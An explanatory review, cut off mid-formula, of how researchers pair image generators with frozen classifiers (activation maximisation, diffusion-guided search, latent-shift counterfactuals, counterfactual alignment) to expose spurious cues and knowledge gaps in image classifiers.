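# Pairing image generators with classifiers to expose spurious cues and knowledge gaps

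## Right answers for the wrong reasons, and what a generator adds

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that scored very well on a standard photo collection but often recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the picture. Removing the tag lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

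A classifier is a model, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image, scores each label on a fixed list, and answers with the highest-scoring label. Researchers train it on labelled photographs, but the training doesn't specify which features should decide the label. A spurious cue, or shortcut, is an image feature that goes with a label in the training data but is not what the label means. Some spurious cues come from the world. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses waterbirds as its running example, because they spend more time in front of water than landbirds do. Other cues come from how the data was gathered, such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs. These came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the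 organisers and participants of the competition built on these photographs overlooked this for many years.

The variable behind a spurious cue is the confounder. If two hospitals stain their tissue samples differently, the hospital is the confounder and the tint of the image is the cue. (In causal inference the word has a narrower meaning, a common cause of two correlated things, and much of the machine-learning literature uses it loosely for the cue itself.)

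A classifier whose accuracy rests largely on a spurious cue is called a Clever Hans classifier, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission of experts had apparently verified the performance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans by having people ask questions to which they did not know the answer. Hans failed, because he had been reading the questioner's posture. Pfungst removed one suspected cue and kept everything else the same to see whether the answers held up, and the cut-out tag and the Ferrari are the same kind of test.

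Some failures come from knowledge gaps rather than spurious cues. A knowledge gap is a kind of image that a person would label easily but the classifier gets wrong because it never learned that variation of the class. For example, a model trained only on horses seen from the side might miss one photographed from above. A single error does not show which fault caused it, since a classifier could miss an untagged horse seen from above for either reason. Adding only the tag or changing only the viewpoint would distinguish the two.

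### What test accuracy hides

Suppose a classifier must tell cancerous tissue from healthy tissue, the images come from two hospitals, and the hospital agrees with the label in 98% of them. Label and hospital together make four groups, which hold 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the images. A classifier that reads only the hospital's tint gets everything right in the two large groups and everything wrong in the two small ones. If the test images have the same proportions as the training images, which they usually do because both come from one collection, the accuracy is

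0.49 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% + 0.01 × 0% + 0.49 × 100% = 98%.

On a test set with equal numbers of images in all four groups, the same classifier scores 50%, no better than chance. Group accuracy reveals this by measuring accuracy separately for each combination of label and confounder, then averaging over the groups or reporting the worst one. Here the average is 50% and the worst is 0%, regardless of how many images are in each group.

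Real classifiers produce results close to those calculated here. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a small standard network on several image collections that they had skewed to these proportions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. They also used an unmodified medical collection of ovarian follicles. Its label is the follicle's stage of growth, which depends on its layers of cells, and the confounder is the follicle's size.

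| Label to predict | Confounder | Accuracy on validation images with the same skew | Average group accuracy on test images | Worst group accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Blond or not | Gender of the person | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
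| Breast cancer metastasis in tissue | Hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

The tissue classifier shows how little warning a developer gets. It made two mistakes on 200 validation images, and the group figures imply that both were in one small group with only two validation examples. A developer who saw 99% accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Training accuracy didn't reveal it either, because the network had also memorised the few exceptions in its training set and scored 100% in every group.

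Some cues affect a classifier more than others. Delzer and Bender attribute the milder result for blond hair to gender being a complex visual feature, which a network must infer from details such as beard, hairstyle and chin, whereas a tint or a watermark is easy to detect. Networks tend to prefer the simpler of two features that predict the label. The follicle collection is a useful check on the artificially skewed datasets because nobody skewed it on purpose. Of its 1,507 images, 776 show small follicles at the early stage and 459 show large ones at the later stage, so a rule based on size alone would classify about 82% of the images correctly.

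Group accuracy can be measured only after someone has identified the confounder and labelled the images for it, so it cannot reveal a spurious cue that nobody has suspected.

### What a heatmap shows and leaves out

Researchers have usually looked for unnamed cues with heatmaps, coloured overlays that show how much each region of an image contributed to the classifier's answer. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists half a dozen standard ways to compute one. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used in the horse discovery, starts with the classifier's score *f(x)* and divides it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel *p* has a portion *R*ₚ, with Σ *R*ₚ = *f(x)*. The heatmap highlights pixels with large portions, and in the horse pictures it highlighted the source tag.

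Heatmaps can change people's minds about whether to trust a classifier. The best-known demonstration, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by snow. The researchers built it to be bad, although later papers often list it among faults that turned up in practice. They hand-picked 20 training pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its answers, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing which image regions had driven the answers, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

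That experiment was an easy test, because snow is large, visible and familiar, and nearly half of the students had guessed it beforehand. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a harder test with planted cues, which are spurious cues that researchers add to the training data so that they know the right answer. The cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as dependent on a cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the associated class, and as sound if every cue moved fewer than 10%. Heatmaps revealed the tag and the stripes when the investigator already knew what to look for and had images containing them, but did less well on the blur. They also falsely indicated a cue in models that did not rely on it. In a companion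 study with 200 participants, none of the explanation methods tested helped people who had not been told about the cue.

Spurious cues are easy to miss partly because there are so many heatmaps to check. Lapuschkin and colleagues had also trained a deep network on the horse photographs, and it correctly relied on the horse and rider. For aeroplanes, though, it used the padding that software adds at the borders to make a picture square, which tends to be plain blue in aeroplane pictures. The researchers missed this when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only after a program sorted the heatmaps into clusters.

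A deeper limit of heatmaps is that they show which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not what about those parts mattered. *Explaining in Style* (2021) points out that heatmaps cannot show attributes such as size or colour well, because these have no location of their own. A follicle would be expected to glow whether the network relied on the number of cell layers or on the diameter. Heatmaps also don't show what would change the answer. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) similarly argues that methods that disturb parts of an image and record the effect can show what caused a decision, but are hard to use for working out what input would have led to a different one.

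### Three kinds of generator

A generator is a network that produces or edits images. Most generators compute an image from a latent code, which is a list of numbers. Changing the numbers changes the image, often in ways a person can name, such as making a face older or a background darker. This lets researchers repeat Pfungst's test on features that can't be physically cut out of an image.

The generative adversarial network, or GAN, goes back to Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Its generator *G* turns a random latent code *z* into an image *G(z)*. During training a second network, the discriminator *D*, receives both real photographs and generated images and outputs the probability that a given one is real. The discriminator's training pushes the quantity

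E[log *D(x)*] + E[log(1 − *D(G(z))*)]

up, where *x* is a real photograph and E stands for an average, while the generator's training pushes it down. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two to police and counterfeiters, each improving because the other does. Once training is over the discriminator has no further role, and a single pass through *G* gives a complete picture.

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a much smaller latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) explains that in a plain autoencoder, a randomly chosen code often decodes to something meaningless because the useful codes are scattered, with gaps between them. The variational autoencoder adds a penalty that pulls the codes towards a smooth bell-shaped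 distribution, so that random codes, and small steps away from a known code, decode to sensible pictures. Its images tend to be blurry because the usual training objective rewards an average over plausible pixels. Its main advantage for examining a classifier is that the encoder can produce a code for an existing photograph, whereas a basic GAN has no encoder.

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Training takes a photograph *x*₀ and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

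*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*,

where *a*ₜ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number *t* grows, until nothing recognisable remains. The network sees the noisy image and the step number and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. Many systems run this process on the compressed code of an autoencoder and decode only the result, an arrangement that Chen (2026), in *How Generative Models Generate*, gives as an example of two generation methods in one system. Diffusion is no longer the only recipe among current text-to-image systems. *LogicVal* (2026) classes Qwen-Image as a diffusion model, FLUX.1-dev as a flow-matching model, which learns the direction in which to move noise towards an image, and GPT Image as autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece.

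### Generator against classifier

The most direct use of a generator is to make a counterfactual image, which is a version of a given image changed as little as possible so that the classifier gives it a different label. Delzer and Bender illustrate this with their smile classifier. Every portrait in that collection carries a watermark, usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. One edit to an unsmiling face turns up the corners of the mouth, and the classifier correctly changes its label to "smiling". Another edit leaves the mouth alone and makes the watermark bolder, and the label again changes to "smiling". The second image is a false counterfactual, because only a spurious cue changed and the true label is still the old one. A heatmap of the same classifier highlights the watermark, but the false counterfactual also shows that the classifier responds to the watermark's boldness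 and that increasing it is enough to change the label.

In outline, a search for a counterfactual image of the photograph *x* looks for the latent code *z* that minimises

*loss*(*f*(*G(z)*), new label) + *λ* · *distance*(*G(z)*, *x*),

where *f* is the classifier and *λ* sets how heavily changes to the picture count against it. The first term is small when the classifier gives the new label, the second when the picture has stayed close to the original. One could run the same search on the pixels directly, without a generator, but the result would usually be an adversarial example, an image with a faint noise-like disturbance that flips the label and tells a person nothing. Searching through a generator keeps the candidates close to realistic pictures, so the change is more likely to be one that a person can see and name.

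This pairing differs from the one inside a GAN, where the discriminator improves along with the generator during training and is then discarded. Here the classifier is the model somebody intends to use, and researchers usually freeze it, keeping its internal numbers fixed while they vary the images. If they have access to those numbers, they can compute the gradient of the classifier's score, which is the direction in which a small change to the image would raise the score fastest, and use it to steer the generator. This technique is called classifier guidance. Without such access, they can still generate many images and record the classifier's answers. Because a frozen classifier does not adapt, any habit the search reveals was already there. The generator need not have been made for the classifier being tested. *DiG-IN* (2023) guides a general diffusion model with any given image classifier,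 and *CPathOGen* (2026) uses a generator of tissue images to test outside pathology models.

Researchers use the pairing in four ways. They can have the generator make the image that the classifier scores highest for a class, which for "dumbbell" included an arm. They can edit a real photograph until the classifier changes its label, as one group did with chest X-rays used to build a COVID-19 classifier. They can generate new scenes, often from written descriptions, and keep those the classifier gets wrong. Or they can test a hypothesis, such as that a classifier needs snow to recognise a wolf, by generating wolves with and without snow.

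## Asking the classifier for its ideal image of a class

The most literal way to find out what a classifier associates with a class is to search for the image that it scores highest. Researchers call this activation maximisation. It needs no photographs, only a frozen classifier and access to its gradients. If *f_c(x)* is the classifier's score for class *c* on image *x*, the goal is the *x* that makes *f_c(x)* as large as possible. Nobody can try every image, so the search climbs towards a high score in small steps:

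1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of *f_c(x)* with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score: *x* ← *x* + *η* · ∂*f_c(x)*/∂*x*, where *η* is the step size.
4. Repeat until a fixed number of steps has passed.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this procedure finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. A very different image might score higher. The procedure also works for a single neuron, one of the small computing units inside the network, using the neuron's output, called its activation, in place of the class score.

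### High scores for meaningless pictures

A search over raw pixels usually produces an image that means nothing to a person. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and followed the gradient until the network's confidence (its score converted to a probability) reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. The researchers also tried an evolutionary search, which changes images at random and keeps the ones that score higher. When they restricted it to regular, patterned images, they did not get the recognisable pictures they had hoped for, but the median confidence over all classes reached 88%, similar to what the network gave real photographs.

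Their explanation is that a classifier learns only to separate the classes from one another. The images it would label "lion" can therefore include many that look nothing like a photograph of a lion, and nothing in the training lowers the scores of those images. They suggested that a model that also estimated how probable an image is could discount them.

The fooling images still contained some features associated with their classes. The one for "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Water is a spurious cue for a starfish, so even these images revealed some information about cues, but a person had to know the label to see it.

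### The dumbbell and the arm

The obvious remedy is to penalise unnatural images by maximising *f_c(x)* − *R(x)*, where *R(x)* is large when *x* does not resemble a photograph. Researchers call this preference for natural images a natural-image prior. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) used a simple prior that required neighbouring pixels to be correlated as they are in photographs. It reported that starting from noise did not work very well without the prior. With it, the search produced distorted but recognisable bananas and other objects.

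They proposed using such images to check whether a network had learned the right features. A fork, for example, needs a handle and two to four tines, while its colour and size should not matter. In their example of a failed check, the images for the dumbbell class did contain dumbbells, but with a muscular arm attached. The researchers concluded that the network had not fully separated the object from the person lifting it. They guessed that it might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm, but their post does not report inspecting the training photographs.

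The arm is good evidence that arm-like shapes raise this network's score for "dumbbell", but it does not prove that the network fails on a bare dumbbell. Suppose a bare dumbbell scores 9, a dumbbell with an arm scores 12, and the highest score for any other label is 5 on both pictures. The search will draw the arm because it raises the score, yet the classifier labels both pictures correctly. If the bare dumbbell scored 3 instead, the search would still draw the arm, but the classifier would get the bare dumbbell wrong. The image also doesn't show whether the network would label an empty-handed arm "dumbbell". Testing the network on photographs of bare dumbbells and empty-handed arms would answer both questions, but Mordvintsev and colleagues did not report any such tests.

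### Searching through a generator

Correlated pixels are a weak description of what photographs look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, replaced the hand-written rule with a trained generator *G*. Their search changes the latent code *z* and leaves the pixels to the generator:

max over *z* of *f_c(G(z))* − *λ*‖*z*‖.

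The gradient runs from the class score back through the image to the code. As in a search for counterfactual images, the generator keeps the results recognisable because it cannot produce most noise-like fooling images. The penalty on ‖*z*‖, the length of the code, discourages extreme codes unlike those used to train *G*. The researchers found a small penalty worked best (*λ* = 0.005), and they also kept each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs.

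They preferred such images to a collection of high-scoring photographs because a high-scoring photograph of a lawn mower on grass doesn't show whether the grass contributed to the score. If a search that started from nothing adds grass to the lawn mower, the grass probably contributed. They also watched ideal images change during training. The image for "swimming trunks" at first showed people against a blue ocean, and gradually came to show the garment itself.

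When the generator is realistic, a well-formed object in an ideal image might come from the generator rather than from anything the classifier learned. To test this, the researchers trained three classifiers on 2,000 classes each. Half were ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half contained altered images. One classifier's altered images had their quarters shuffled, another's had swapped colours, and the third's were blurry. The researchers used the same generator as before. The ideal images for the altered classes still came out cut up, miscoloured or blurry, so the generator had not hidden what the classifiers had learned.

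This test does not rule out that a generator adds an object the classifier does not need. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, compared the 2016 method with their own on the same classifier. For the class "bee", the older method drew bees and theirs drew flowers with no bee. For "flagpole" theirs drew the US flag, and for "dog sled" it drew dogs, snow and trees. They argue that the older generator keeps to the kinds of images it was trained on and so can hide a spurious cue. The two results for "bee" are compatible, since a classifier can give high scores to both bees and flowers. The flowers are more useful for finding faults, because they suggest that the score can rise without a bee.

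### Searching through captions

DiffExplainer uses a text-to-image diffusion model, which represents each word of a caption as a vector, a list of numbers. The method adjusts one word's vector until the resulting images score highly for the class. It draws fresh random noise at every step, so the vector has to work for many images. Fixed words around that word can narrow the search, for instance to textures with "a texture of".

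Pennisi and colleagues compared the method's labels with human labels from the Salient ImageNet dataset. For each class in that dataset, people had labelled the five neurons that mattered most to the class score as either core (responding to the object) or spurious. The comparison covered 90 classes, 15 for each number of spurious neurons from zero to five. For each neuron, DiffExplainer generated ten images that raised both the neuron's activation and the class score. Another program then outlined the object. If the object took up too little of the images on average, the method counted the neuron as spurious.

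For living things, the method agreed with the human labels more than 80% of the time in classes where either all five neurons or none were spurious. Agreement was also high for the corresponding classes of inanimate objects. In classes with a mix of spurious and non-spurious neurons, it fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing because the selection of classes makes exactly half of the labels in that group spurious. The researchers attribute the drop to the human labels, which were based on heatmaps and distorted images. Another possible reason is that every image also had to raise the class score, which may have made the images for a class's five neurons look alike. That would produce high agreement in the uniform classes and low agreement in the mixed ones. The result therefore supports using the method to check whether a class depends on a spurious cue, but gives little reason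 to trust it to identify which neuron carries the cue.

Planting a cue in the training data avoids the dispute about labels. The same researchers trained a classifier to estimate age from faces, using data in which each age band contained only one ethnic group. The images generated for each band showed people from that band's ethnic group. The researchers presented these images as examples and did not measure how often the method worked.

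Two later methods make the result easier to interpret. The vector that DiffExplainer finds need not correspond to any real word, so people can interpret it only through the images it produces. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restrict the search to real words, which a language model fills into blanks in a caption. They say activation maximisation had made little progress in recent years, partly because its images were hard to interpret. In their study, 100 people compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with the highlighted regions of real photographs. Participants more often saw DEXTER's images as resembling those regions in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's as resembling them in shape, texture or colour.

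*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) does not use gradients. A language model proposes a concept, a text-to-image model generates five pictures of it, and the concept's score is the average activation of the neuron being studied. The language model is then given the scores so far and proposes another concept, and the process runs for ten rounds. One neuron first labelled "pool table" responded more strongly to "weightlifting". Gradient methods have often used older generators because they have to hold the whole generator in memory, but LINE can use newer ones.

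### DiG-IN and its three uses

The method in *DiG-IN* adjusts more than a caption. It runs the diffusion model Stable Diffusion in a mode that adds no randomness along the way, so the starting noise and the text inputs completely determine the finished image. At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction with the caption and one with an empty caption, and exaggerates the difference so that the image follows the text more closely. The search can therefore change three things:

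- the starting noise;
- the vectors that encode the caption, with a separate copy for each denoising step;
- the vectors that encode the empty caption, also with a separate copy for each step.

The gradient runs from the classifier back through every denoising step to these numbers, while the classifier and the diffusion model stay frozen. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so the program recomputes them as needed. A user chooses what to look for by choosing the quantity to maximise.

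The search can maximize the disagreement between two classifiers, *p*₁(*c* | *x*) − *p*₂(*c* | *x*), where each *p* is a classifier's confidence that image *x* shows class *c*. The researchers compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, a vision-language model that labels an image by comparing it with the text of each class name. Starting from pictures of waffle irons, the search arrived at plain waffles, which CLIP confidently labelled "waffle iron" and the other classifier did not. In other searches, CLIP labelled stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". For "space bar", the search produced the words "space bar" against a background of outer space. CLIP made the same mistakes on real images of these kinds from a large web collection, so the errors do not depend on a quirk of Stable Diffusion.

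Another choice is the activation of one neuron. One classifier had four neurons that responded to water, but each responded strongly only to its own type. The caption "a photograph of water" barely activated two of them, so someone guessing captions could easily have missed what those two responded to.

The neuron search can also start from a real photograph and keep the object nearly fixed while the background changes. The researchers tried this on a neuron that human annotators had marked as spurious for the class "fiddler crab". Raising the neuron's activation added sand, and lowering it removed sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly even though the crab itself barely did. About 86% of the neuron's response in the edited images came from outside the crab, compared with 50% for a neuron marked as core for the same class. The researchers note that their method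 inflates both figures because it limits changes to the object, so more of them occur in the background.

These edits show that sand influences the label when a crab is present. To test whether a background cue can produce a label by itself, the researchers edited photographs of other classes. When they changed the surface of the water around a fireboat, using a cue from an earlier catalogue of spurious features, the classifier labeled the image "great white shark", even though the boat was still visible and the image contained no part of a shark.

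The remaining use is the counterfactual image. The method first finds the noise and text vectors that reproduce a given photograph, and replaces the old class name in its caption with the new one. It then maximises

log *p*(new label | *x*) − *d*(*x*, *x*₀),

where *x*₀ is the original photograph and *d* measures changes outside the object. In a study with 30 participants, people preferred these edits to those of an earlier diffusion method in 59.5% of comparisons and preferred the earlier method in 18.1%. The researchers had left out pairs in which either method failed to reach 80% confidence in the new label.

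The edits also helped to explain why CLIP mislabelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. When the researchers edited some of these photographs until CLIP labelled them viaducts, the arch changed shape. CLIP seems to separate the two classes by the shape of the arch, although the labels differ in material. These counterfactuals are suited to finding cues like this one, on the object itself. They are less likely to reveal a background cue such as sand, because *d* penalises changes to the background. No version of the search can reveal a cue that Stable Diffusion cannot draw.

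### Can the pictures be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't trust your eyes* that ideal images are unreliable explanations. They showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its ideal images show almost anything while its answers on photographs hardly change. Few developers would do this to their own model, so it matters more whether the images mislead when the network has not been altered.

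The researchers compared how a standard ImageNet classifier processed ideal images and photographs by measuring how similar their activations were in every layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. If the ideal image of a cat explained how the network recognises cats, its similarity to photographs of cats should be close to 1. Through the first two thirds of the layers it was close to 0, which means the ideal image was about as unlike a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

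They also proved that, for a general neural network, a person can know exactly which images give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, without being guaranteed to predict its activation on any other image. The person may not even be able to tell whether it will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range, because many different functions have the same highest and lowest points. The dumbbell is an everyday example, since the arm in the image is consistent with both a classifier that recognises bare dumbbells and one that does not.

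The similarity test used images made without a trained generator, so it does not show how the more natural images from diffusion models would do. The mathematical limit is harder to avoid, because a high score for one image, however realistic, does not determine the scores of others. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using ideal images to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and combining them with real examples. The waffle search in *DiG-IN* did this, using a generated image to suggest an error and real images to confirm it.

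A later method, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), adjusts an image until the activations it causes inside the network have a similar distribution to those caused by real photographs of the class, rather than searching for the highest score. It uses no trained generator, because a generator would make it unclear which parts of the picture came from the classifier. One common network assigned 99.9% of the images made from it to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for a leading older method that maximised activation. CLIP, which had no part in making the images, recognised 66.6% of them, against 12.9% for the older method and 69.1% for real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, people who saw the images without labels also described them more accurately.

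These images are easier to recognise, but they reflect the reference photographs as well as the classifier. VITAL would probably do well on the similarity test of Geirhos and colleagues, but this would prove little because its search directly copies the activations of real photographs. If every reference photograph of a dumbbell includes an arm, VITAL may draw the arm even if the classifier would recognise the dumbbell without it, so the arm alone doesn't show that the classifier relies on a spurious cue.

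## Editing a photograph with a GAN or autoencoder until the label flips

Editing a real photograph leaves an original to compare with the result. A search that builds a picture from nothing doesn't allow this comparison, which is one reason the arm beside the dumbbell is hard to interpret. If an edit changes only the background and the classifier gives the edited picture a different label, then the change of background was enough to change the label on that photograph.

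The general recipe has five steps:

1. An encoder turns the photograph *x* into a latent code *z*₀.
2. A search moves the code in a direction that changes the classifier's score.
3. A decoder, or the generator of a GAN, turns the new code into a picture.
4. The classifier scores that picture, and the search continues until the label flips.
5. A person compares the edited picture with the picture decoded from *z*₀. Encoding and decoding alter a photograph slightly, so comparing with the photograph itself would mix those alterations with the edit.

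*xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) starts at *z*₀ and uses gradient descent to minimise a weighted sum of the usual two terms, a label term for reaching the new label and a closeness term for staying near the photograph.

The methods in this section date from 2018 to 2023. Newer work mostly edits with diffusion models, as the counterfactual search in *DiG-IN* does, because one diffusion model can draw most everyday subjects, while researchers usually train a GAN or a small autoencoder on a single kind of picture, such as faces. The older methods still matter because they established the basic procedure and many of the tests for it.

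### An example with two numbers

Suppose the latent code has only two numbers, *a* for the object and *b* for the background, and the classifier's score is *a* + 3*b*. The label flips when the score reaches 0. A photograph with the code (1, 1) has a score of 4.

The gradient of the score is (1, 3). A step *t* against the gradient changes the code to (1 − *t*, 1 − 3*t*) and the score to 4 − 10*t*, which reaches 0 at *t* = 0.4. The edit ends at (0.6, −0.2). The background has moved three times as far as the object (1.2 versus 0.4), so the edited picture shows a similar object in clearly different surroundings.

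This edit is the shortest straight-line route to a score of 0, with a length of about 1.26. Changing only the background would take a slightly longer move, 1.33, but the resulting picture would be easier to interpret. Changing only the object would take a move of 4. If the closeness term sums the absolute changes instead of measuring straight-line distance, the background-only edit is shorter, at 1.33 compared with 1.6 for the first edit.

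The result also depends on how the generator represents the picture. Suppose another generator encodes the same background in units a tenth of the size. The starting code is now (1, 10) and the score is *a* + 0.3*b*. The same kind of gradient step moves the object by 3.67 and the background by 1.1 small units, or 0.11 of the old ones. The classifier hasn't changed, but the edit now changes almost only the object. An edit that leaves the background unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use it.

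### Early tests and progressive exaggeration

Joshi and colleagues tested their search with a planted cue. They trained two classifiers to tell black hair from blond hair in celebrity photographs, the first on all the suitable faces and the second on only black-haired men and blond women, so that gender perfectly predicted hair colour in the second classifier's training data. They then edited faces until the hair label flipped, and used a separate classifier to check whether the gender had changed too. Gender changed in 17% of the edits for the first classifier and 43% for the second.

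The difference shows that the edits respond to the planted cue. The 17% is harder to interpret, because the ordinary classifier may also have relied partly on gender, or the generator may have changed the rest of the face along with the hair.

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, replaced the search with a trained editor. Their generator receives a photograph and a number *δ*, and returns a version of the photograph whose score should be *f(x)* + *δ*. A user can turn *δ* like a knob and watch a face pass gradually from "not smiling" to "smiling". The training enforces three conditions:

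- The edited picture must look realistic, which a GAN discriminator checks.
- The classifier's score must change by the requested amount.
- Setting *δ* to 0 must return the original, and applying −*δ* to an edited picture must undo the edit.

The last condition discourages changes unrelated to the score. Small details can still disappear, so *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2021), which works with chest X-rays, adds a penalty for losing objects such as pacemakers. *DISSECT* (2021) points out that progressive exaggeration also finds only one way to flip the label. If a classifier responds to both the mouth and the hair, the series may change both together, so a viewer can't tell how much each contributed.

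### Latent shift and counterfactual alignment

Latent shift needs no special training and barely any search. Joseph Paul Cohen and others introduced it in 2021 for chest X-rays, and Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, applied it to faces and birds. It computes the gradient once, at the starting code, and subtracts a multiple of it:

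*z*_λ = *z*₀ − *λ* · ∂*f*(*D*(*z*₀))/∂*z*,

where *D* is the decoder. The program raises *λ* in steps until the score, which lies between 0 and 1, has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. There is no closeness term, and the edit stays moderate only because the program stops early. The two-number example is a latent shift with *λ* = 0.4. There the gradient was the same everywhere, but in a real network it changes along the way, so a long step in the original direction can stop lowering the score.

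One autoencoder can edit images for many classifiers because it is trained without them. Each edit takes a few seconds on a graphics processor. The slow part is looking at thousands of edited pictures and naming what changed in each.

Counterfactual alignment automates part of that work by showing the edited picture to other classifiers. Cohen and colleagues edit a face to lower the score for, say, "smiling", and then record what happens to the score for "arched eyebrows". Their measure is

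relative change = change in the other classifier's score / change in the edited classifier's score.

If the smiling score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the eyebrow score from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A value near 0 means the edit barely changed the other classifier's score, and a negative value means that score rose. The researchers chose relative change over correlation because a correlation can be high even when the other score barely moves.

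The measure depends on which of the two attributes is edited. On one set of test faces, edits that lowered the smiling score lowered the "high cheekbones" score nearly as much (0.90), but edits that lowered the cheekbones score hardly affected the smiling score (0.04).

The researchers compared relative changes with correlations in the training labels, using about 400 images per class. "Male" and "big nose" often occurred together in the labels and in the classifiers' predictions, but had a low relative change. This suggests that a classifier can be trained on two attributes that often occur together without using one to predict the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were weakly correlated in the labels but had a high relative change, and the researchers conclude that the classifier introduced this link. However, the scores may also move together because the 40 face classifiers share every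 layer except the last, or because the autoencoder can't reshape a nose without affecting the mouth.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a classifier they had deliberately made faulty by adding 0.3 times the eyebrow score to the smiling score. On their example face, the relative change between smiling and eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the eyebrows visibly changed in the edited picture. This was an easy test because it used one face and detected the cue with the same classifier that the researchers had added to create it. A classifier that learned a cue from skewed photographs might be harder to catch.

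The waterbirds tests come closer to that situation. The dataset places photographs of birds on water or land backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. Cohen and colleagues edited 4,097 test images to lower the waterbird score and measured the effect on a classifier for water backgrounds. The relative change was 0.35 for an ordinary model and 0.25 for a model trained with GroupDRO, a method that aims for low error in the worst group. It was 0.42 for a model trained with Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight in a second round of training to images that the model got wrong in the first. The paper's abstract lists Just Train Twice among the methods for which the measure detected a reduction, but here the change was larger than for the ordinary model.

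The increase supports the measure, because Just Train Twice also failed to improve the classifier. On birds against the "wrong" background, the three models had AUCs of 0.69, 0.92 and 0.65. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random waterbird above a random landbird, so 0.5 is chance.) The more accurate the model, the lower its relative change. But the GroupDRO model performed well and still had a relative change of 0.25, so relative change can't be read as the share of the score that comes from the background. Cohen and colleagues say their autoencoder, which came from another project and was trained on a broad range of photographs, had trouble editing birds.

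A small relative change can be misleading too. One classifier for blond hair had an AUC of only 0.77 on faces whose hair colour and gender went against the usual pattern. Training designed to suppress gender raised the AUC to 0.93, so the original classifier must have relied considerably on gender. Yet the original's relative change with a "male" classifier was only −0.08, which an investigator scanning a long list would probably ignore.

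The other classifiers can also have faults. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both give lower scores when an image contains a beach. Editing a beach into a picture of a cow would lower both scores, and someone who judged only by the classifiers' names might conclude that the cow classifier relied on chicken features.

### StylEx and single attributes

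A gradient step usually changes several attributes at once. *Explaining in Style* introduced StylEx, which looks for individual attributes that affect the score. Its generator is a version of StyleGAN2, a GAN with layers controlled by a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Earlier work had found that a single coordinate often controls a single visible attribute.

An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns what varies among the photographs, which may not include what the classifier responds to. StylEx therefore uses the classifier while training the generator. The classifier stays frozen, but the generator receives its scores as an extra input, and the training adds a penalty

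*D*_KL[*f(x′)* ‖ *f(x)*],

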